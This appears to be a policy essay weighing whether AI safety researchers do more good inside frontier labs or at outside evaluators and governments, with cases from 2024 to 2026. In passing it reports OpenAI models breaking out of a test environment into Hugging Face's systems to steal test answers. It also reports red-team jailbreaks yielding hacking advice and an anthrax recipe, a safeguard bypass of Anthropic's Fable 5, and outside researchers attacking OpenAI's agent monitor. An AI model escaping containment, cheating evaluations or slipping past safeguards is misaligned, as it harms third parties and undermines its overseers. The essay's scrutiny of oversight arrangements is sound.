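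The work in the previous sections partly supports Irving's argument. Former lab staff and their colleagues developed safety case templates, time horizons and audit levels without owning a frontier model. But most of this work is for measuring or judging models, and Irving's claim is also about making them safe. The evidence for that part is much thinner, because the Alignment Project chose its first 60 grants only in early 2026.

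Irving's argument for variety is better. He does not think any single approach to alignment is very likely to work, and he thinks the labs are concentrating on a fairly narrow set. If ten unrelated approaches each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 40%. If all ten were versions of the same idea and failed for the same reason, it would stay close to 5%. Real approaches fall somewhere between these extremes, but this is why an unusual project outside a lab could be more useful than another good researcher on a lab team, even if the outsider has worse access.

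Irving also had reasons to want this to be true. He was about to found a non-profit that would need donors and recruits, and both would be easier to find if independent research looked promising. But he has led teams at two labs and in government, so few people are better placed to compare them.

The biggest difficulty for his argument is that a method invented outside a lab must eventually work on the most capable models, and only a lab can try it in a full-scale training run. Work that needs a lab could therefore be a small share of safety research projects, yet almost every successful project would still have to include it. Theoretical work, such as that of Irving's new organisation, Resolution, can go further than most research before it needs a lab.

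## Did leaving cost them influence over lab decisions?

Researchers who leave a lab can no longer attend the meetings where people decide what to train and when to release it. What influence they lost depends on what they could do there. Most safety researchers could only give advice, and very few could block a decision.

| Kind of influence | Safety researcher at a lab | Researcher at an outside body |
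|---|---|---|
| Doing the safety work | Yes, on the models that customers will use | Partly, through tests and methods that a lab may adopt |
| Advising the people who decide | Often, if senior | Sometimes at labs, more often in government |
| Formal power to stop something | Almost never | Almost never, though some officials have it |
| Changing the rules or public opinion | Some, within limits the employer sets | More, within confidentiality agreements |

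The biggest loss is in hands-on work. Lab staff can change a model before it reaches customers, whereas an outsider usually has to report a fault and hope that the lab fixes it. Outsiders do sometimes test a lab's internal systems, if the lab lets them. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from the non-profit Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

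### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith made the opposite move in November 2025, leaving a grant-maker for Anthropic after nearly seven years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets it out. He was unsure about the decision but thought working at a lab might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety. He also thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the world should be able to restrain its development.

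His job is an example of work that is hard to do from outside. Anyone can criticise the document or test how Claude behaves, but only Anthropic's staff can write the next version and train a model on it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, safety researchers can put pressure on several labs at once by choosing where to work, and they give up that influence when they leave the industry.

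Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, so this is not neutral evidence. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates who want to seem like a good cultural fit may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A rival would then get a false idea of what attracts researchers.

The objection about equity is harder to answer. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of a lab's stock and finds a fault that would delay its next model. If the delay lowers the share price by 10%, reporting the fault costs the researcher $500,000. One of Carlsmith's readers asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work could lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release.

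Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the equity for now, arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the stock lose its value, and reconsider as he learned more about the job. The sum was too large to refuse casually, partly because he might give some of it away. He also pointed out that a salary can make people reluctant to cause trouble even if they own no shares.

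A lab could reduce the problem by paying its safety staff the same total amount, but in cash rather than shares. Paying them less would be worse, because strong researchers who care about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead. Carlsmith considered these options without settling on one. Many outside bodies avoid this particular conflict by banning the shares or taking people who hold them off the relevant work, which gives them an advantage on this point.

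Safety staff can also have little authority inside a lab. Managers at OpenAI, for example, refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. In a more recent example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

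OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought an incident involving an unreleased model might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, but it did deactivate the model and restrict researchers' access to it. If executives decide whether the condition for a pause has been met, the written pledge gives safety staff much less power than it seems to.

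Respected researchers also lend their employer credibility. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Some of them presumably went on to make its models more capable, and he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the race.

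An employee can disagree with a lab in public, as Carlsmith's post shows. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Readers can't tell whether that affected what he wrote, which is roughly the problem Brundage wanted to avoid by leaving OpenAI.

Despite these objections, there is still a case for staying when someone's work directly shapes a model, but the objections are much more serious for someone whose main job is to tell executives what they don't want to hear.

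### The case for leaving

The best argument for leaving is that one lab can't solve the problem by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leaders across the industry agreed AI might soon have to slow down, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A researcher who persuades one lab to wait six months may achieve little if its competitors carry on. Rules that bind every lab could achieve more, but labs can't impose them on one another.

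Irving made a version of this argument when he joined the UK institute. He thought people find it easier to avoid a risky action when they have safe and beneficial alternatives, and that governments could create many more of these. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he still believed this, but added that governments' room to act had seemed to shrink after he arrived and had only recently grown enormously again. An outsider's influence can therefore depend heavily on politics, even if the quality of the research stays the same.

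Former employees' knowledge of a lab also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 knows how it made decisions that year, which may be a poor guide to how it makes them in 2026. If the staff most worried about safety leave first, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and executives hear fewer objections.

A resignation can attract attention, but a person can use it only once per employer. The blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream in 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. That may overstate the resignation's effect, because the Hugging Face incident had also alarmed people that summer.

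Staff can also influence politics without resigning. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political group that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for AI companies. Fearn (2026) explained in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the group was partly a response to Leading the Future, a political network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That network had announced more than $100 million in backing, about 465 times as much as the seven employees gave.

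### Seoul and the British tests

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Irving, who had joined the UK institute the month before, recalls that in his first few days colleagues asked him to help word the commitments and check the technical details.

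Small differences in wording can matter a lot in a document like this. A company that promises to assess models "before release", for example, has promised nothing about models it only uses internally. At DeepMind, Irving could have commented on behalf of one signatory, but at the institute he worked for one of the summit's two host governments, on a text meant for the whole industry. Leaving gave him influence that he would probably not have had at a lab.

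His own influence is harder to judge, because no public record shows which phrases are his, and another technical expert might have caught the same mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies of this kind in 2023, so the summit mostly spread the practice to other companies. The promises were also voluntary, and the uncertainty over OpenAI's "critical" threshold shows how much room companies still have to interpret their own rules.

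The UK institute's tests have had a more direct effect. Its red team recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In another test, the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. The team shares such findings with the companies. Its leader, Xander Davies, said the companies try to fix the problems, report back and "actually strengthen their system with us".

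Davies has an interest in describing his team's work as useful, but a lab also has good reason to fix a fault like this, because it would not want to be known for a chatbot that helps people make anthrax. Repairing a safeguard is also usually cheaper than cancelling a model. The tests therefore show that the institute can influence how a lab releases a model, but they are much weaker evidence that it could persuade a lab not to release one.

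Lab-trained staff contributed to this only indirectly. Leung and Irving helped run and advise the institute, but Davies came from Harvard. Irving says much of the institute's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

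The government had stopped a frontier model that was already on sale. No lab-trained safety researcher is known to have taken part in the decision.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced it to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way around its safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that other models already available carried the same risks, and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

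There are other explanations for the order. Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, notes that some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. Others saw the order as the latest stage of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. More than one explanation could be true, since officials who already distrusted the company may have been quicker to act when Amazon gave them a reason.

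Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government instead acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Transformer noted that many safety advocates had long wanted officials to be able to block a dangerous model, but called this the worst version of such a system.

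The department soon let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Researchers at the US institute tested those safeguards, so government evaluators did help restore access to the models. Christiano still worked with the institute, but nothing public shows whether he took part in the testing.

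This episode weakens both sides of the argument about leaving. Anthropic's employees couldn't keep the models on sale, and independent evaluators had no power to withdraw them. The people with influence were a business partner who had access to the White House and officials who had a legal power designed for something else. Former lab researchers could have helped officials decide in advance what counts as a dangerous bypass and how a company can show that it has fixed one, which would be a more useful role for them than triggering the next ban.

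### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

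The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The early signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The tally used employee numbers from LinkedIn. The shares among researchers were presumably higher.

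The letter had force because people inside the labs signed it, and politicians have heard warnings from outsiders for years. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI for another lab in 2024.

Former lab staff helped from outside. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, founded Guidelight, according to an article on Encode AI's website. Neither is in the earlier table of nine people, which shows how incomplete such lists are. It isn't clear who had the idea for the statement or how much of the organising each group did, but this is probably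 the best example of insiders and former insiders achieving something together that neither could easily have done alone.

Many people signed, but they agreed on less than a reader might assume. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

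Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is fair to a chief executive who signed, but much less fair to an engineer. The signatories answered that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. That is a good reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive would need to wait for the government before taking smaller precautions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation, though far fewer employees would probably have signed a stronger text.

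OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of that day's news. The effect on governments was less encouraging. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but there is no evidence that the letter caused this.

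### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned in September 2026 with more formal authority than he had when he led its alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with.

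Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. According to Fortune (2025), he has said its concerns range from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effect of AI models on people's mental health.

Christiano has less power on the company's own board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was becoming a director of both OpenAI and its non-profit, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at the company. He can still argue with the directors there. The safety committee is not publicly known to have held back a model, so it is hard to say how much its power matters in practice.

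With this appointment, the government lost Christiano's help with the work he knows best. Much of his work at the US institute had been evaluating frontier models, but as an adviser there he now stays out of all evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. The recusal is clearly right, since he would otherwise help the government judge OpenAI and its competitors while also helping to govern OpenAI.

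Leaving probably helped Christiano get the seat. The Foundation praised his government experience and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and an employee who had stayed since 2021 could not have offered either. But he was already one of the best-known people in the field when he left, and most departing researchers are unlikely to be offered a board seat five years later.

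Outside pressure also shaped the position he took. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, and the Foundation says his appointment builds on commitments that came out of those reviews. State officials may therefore have done as much as anyone on a safety team to make the seat valuable.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the labs

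An outsider might regain some of an employee's access without joining a board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that every frontier company admit a permanent team from an outside evaluator such as METR and give it access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

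Anthropic committed to the plan at once. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In his November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. His five principles for a future law were embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace of development.

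Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He linked to METR's investigation of the incident, so an organisation founded by a former lab researcher supplied some of the evidence. But he was also responding to an accident at a rival company, so outside researchers do not deserve most of the credit.

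The plan would fill the largest gap in what outside testers can see. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to. For instance, they could see whether a lab had rewarded a model for harmless-looking reasoning, which someone who tests only the finished model may never discover.

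But under the September plan, the evaluators only verify and report, and the company still decides what to do. Until a law requires evaluators, a company can also end the arrangement or choose an evaluator it finds easier to work with. Bank supervision is a discouraging precedent. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

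The evaluators' independence would be under more strain if they worked inside the labs, beside the people they were judging, perhaps for years. Some would probably receive job offers. They would also learn more secrets that they could not discuss in public. A former OpenAI employee who joined METR to speak freely could end up working inside OpenAI again, bound by a confidentiality agreement and without shares.

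Zvi's objection to the idea of a race to the top also applies here. If a company's safety practices are too weak, an evaluator's confirmation that it follows them provides very little assurance. Alberto noted that some readers suspected Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's flotation. That suspicion is a reason to check what the evaluators actually get to see, but the motive for granting access matters much less if the access is real.

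Evaluators would also be hard to find, since METR already struggles to hire. Putting a team of eight at each of the five companies that took part in its pilot risk assessments would take 40 people, more than METR's whole staff in summer 2026. Many of the people best qualified for the job already work at the labs.
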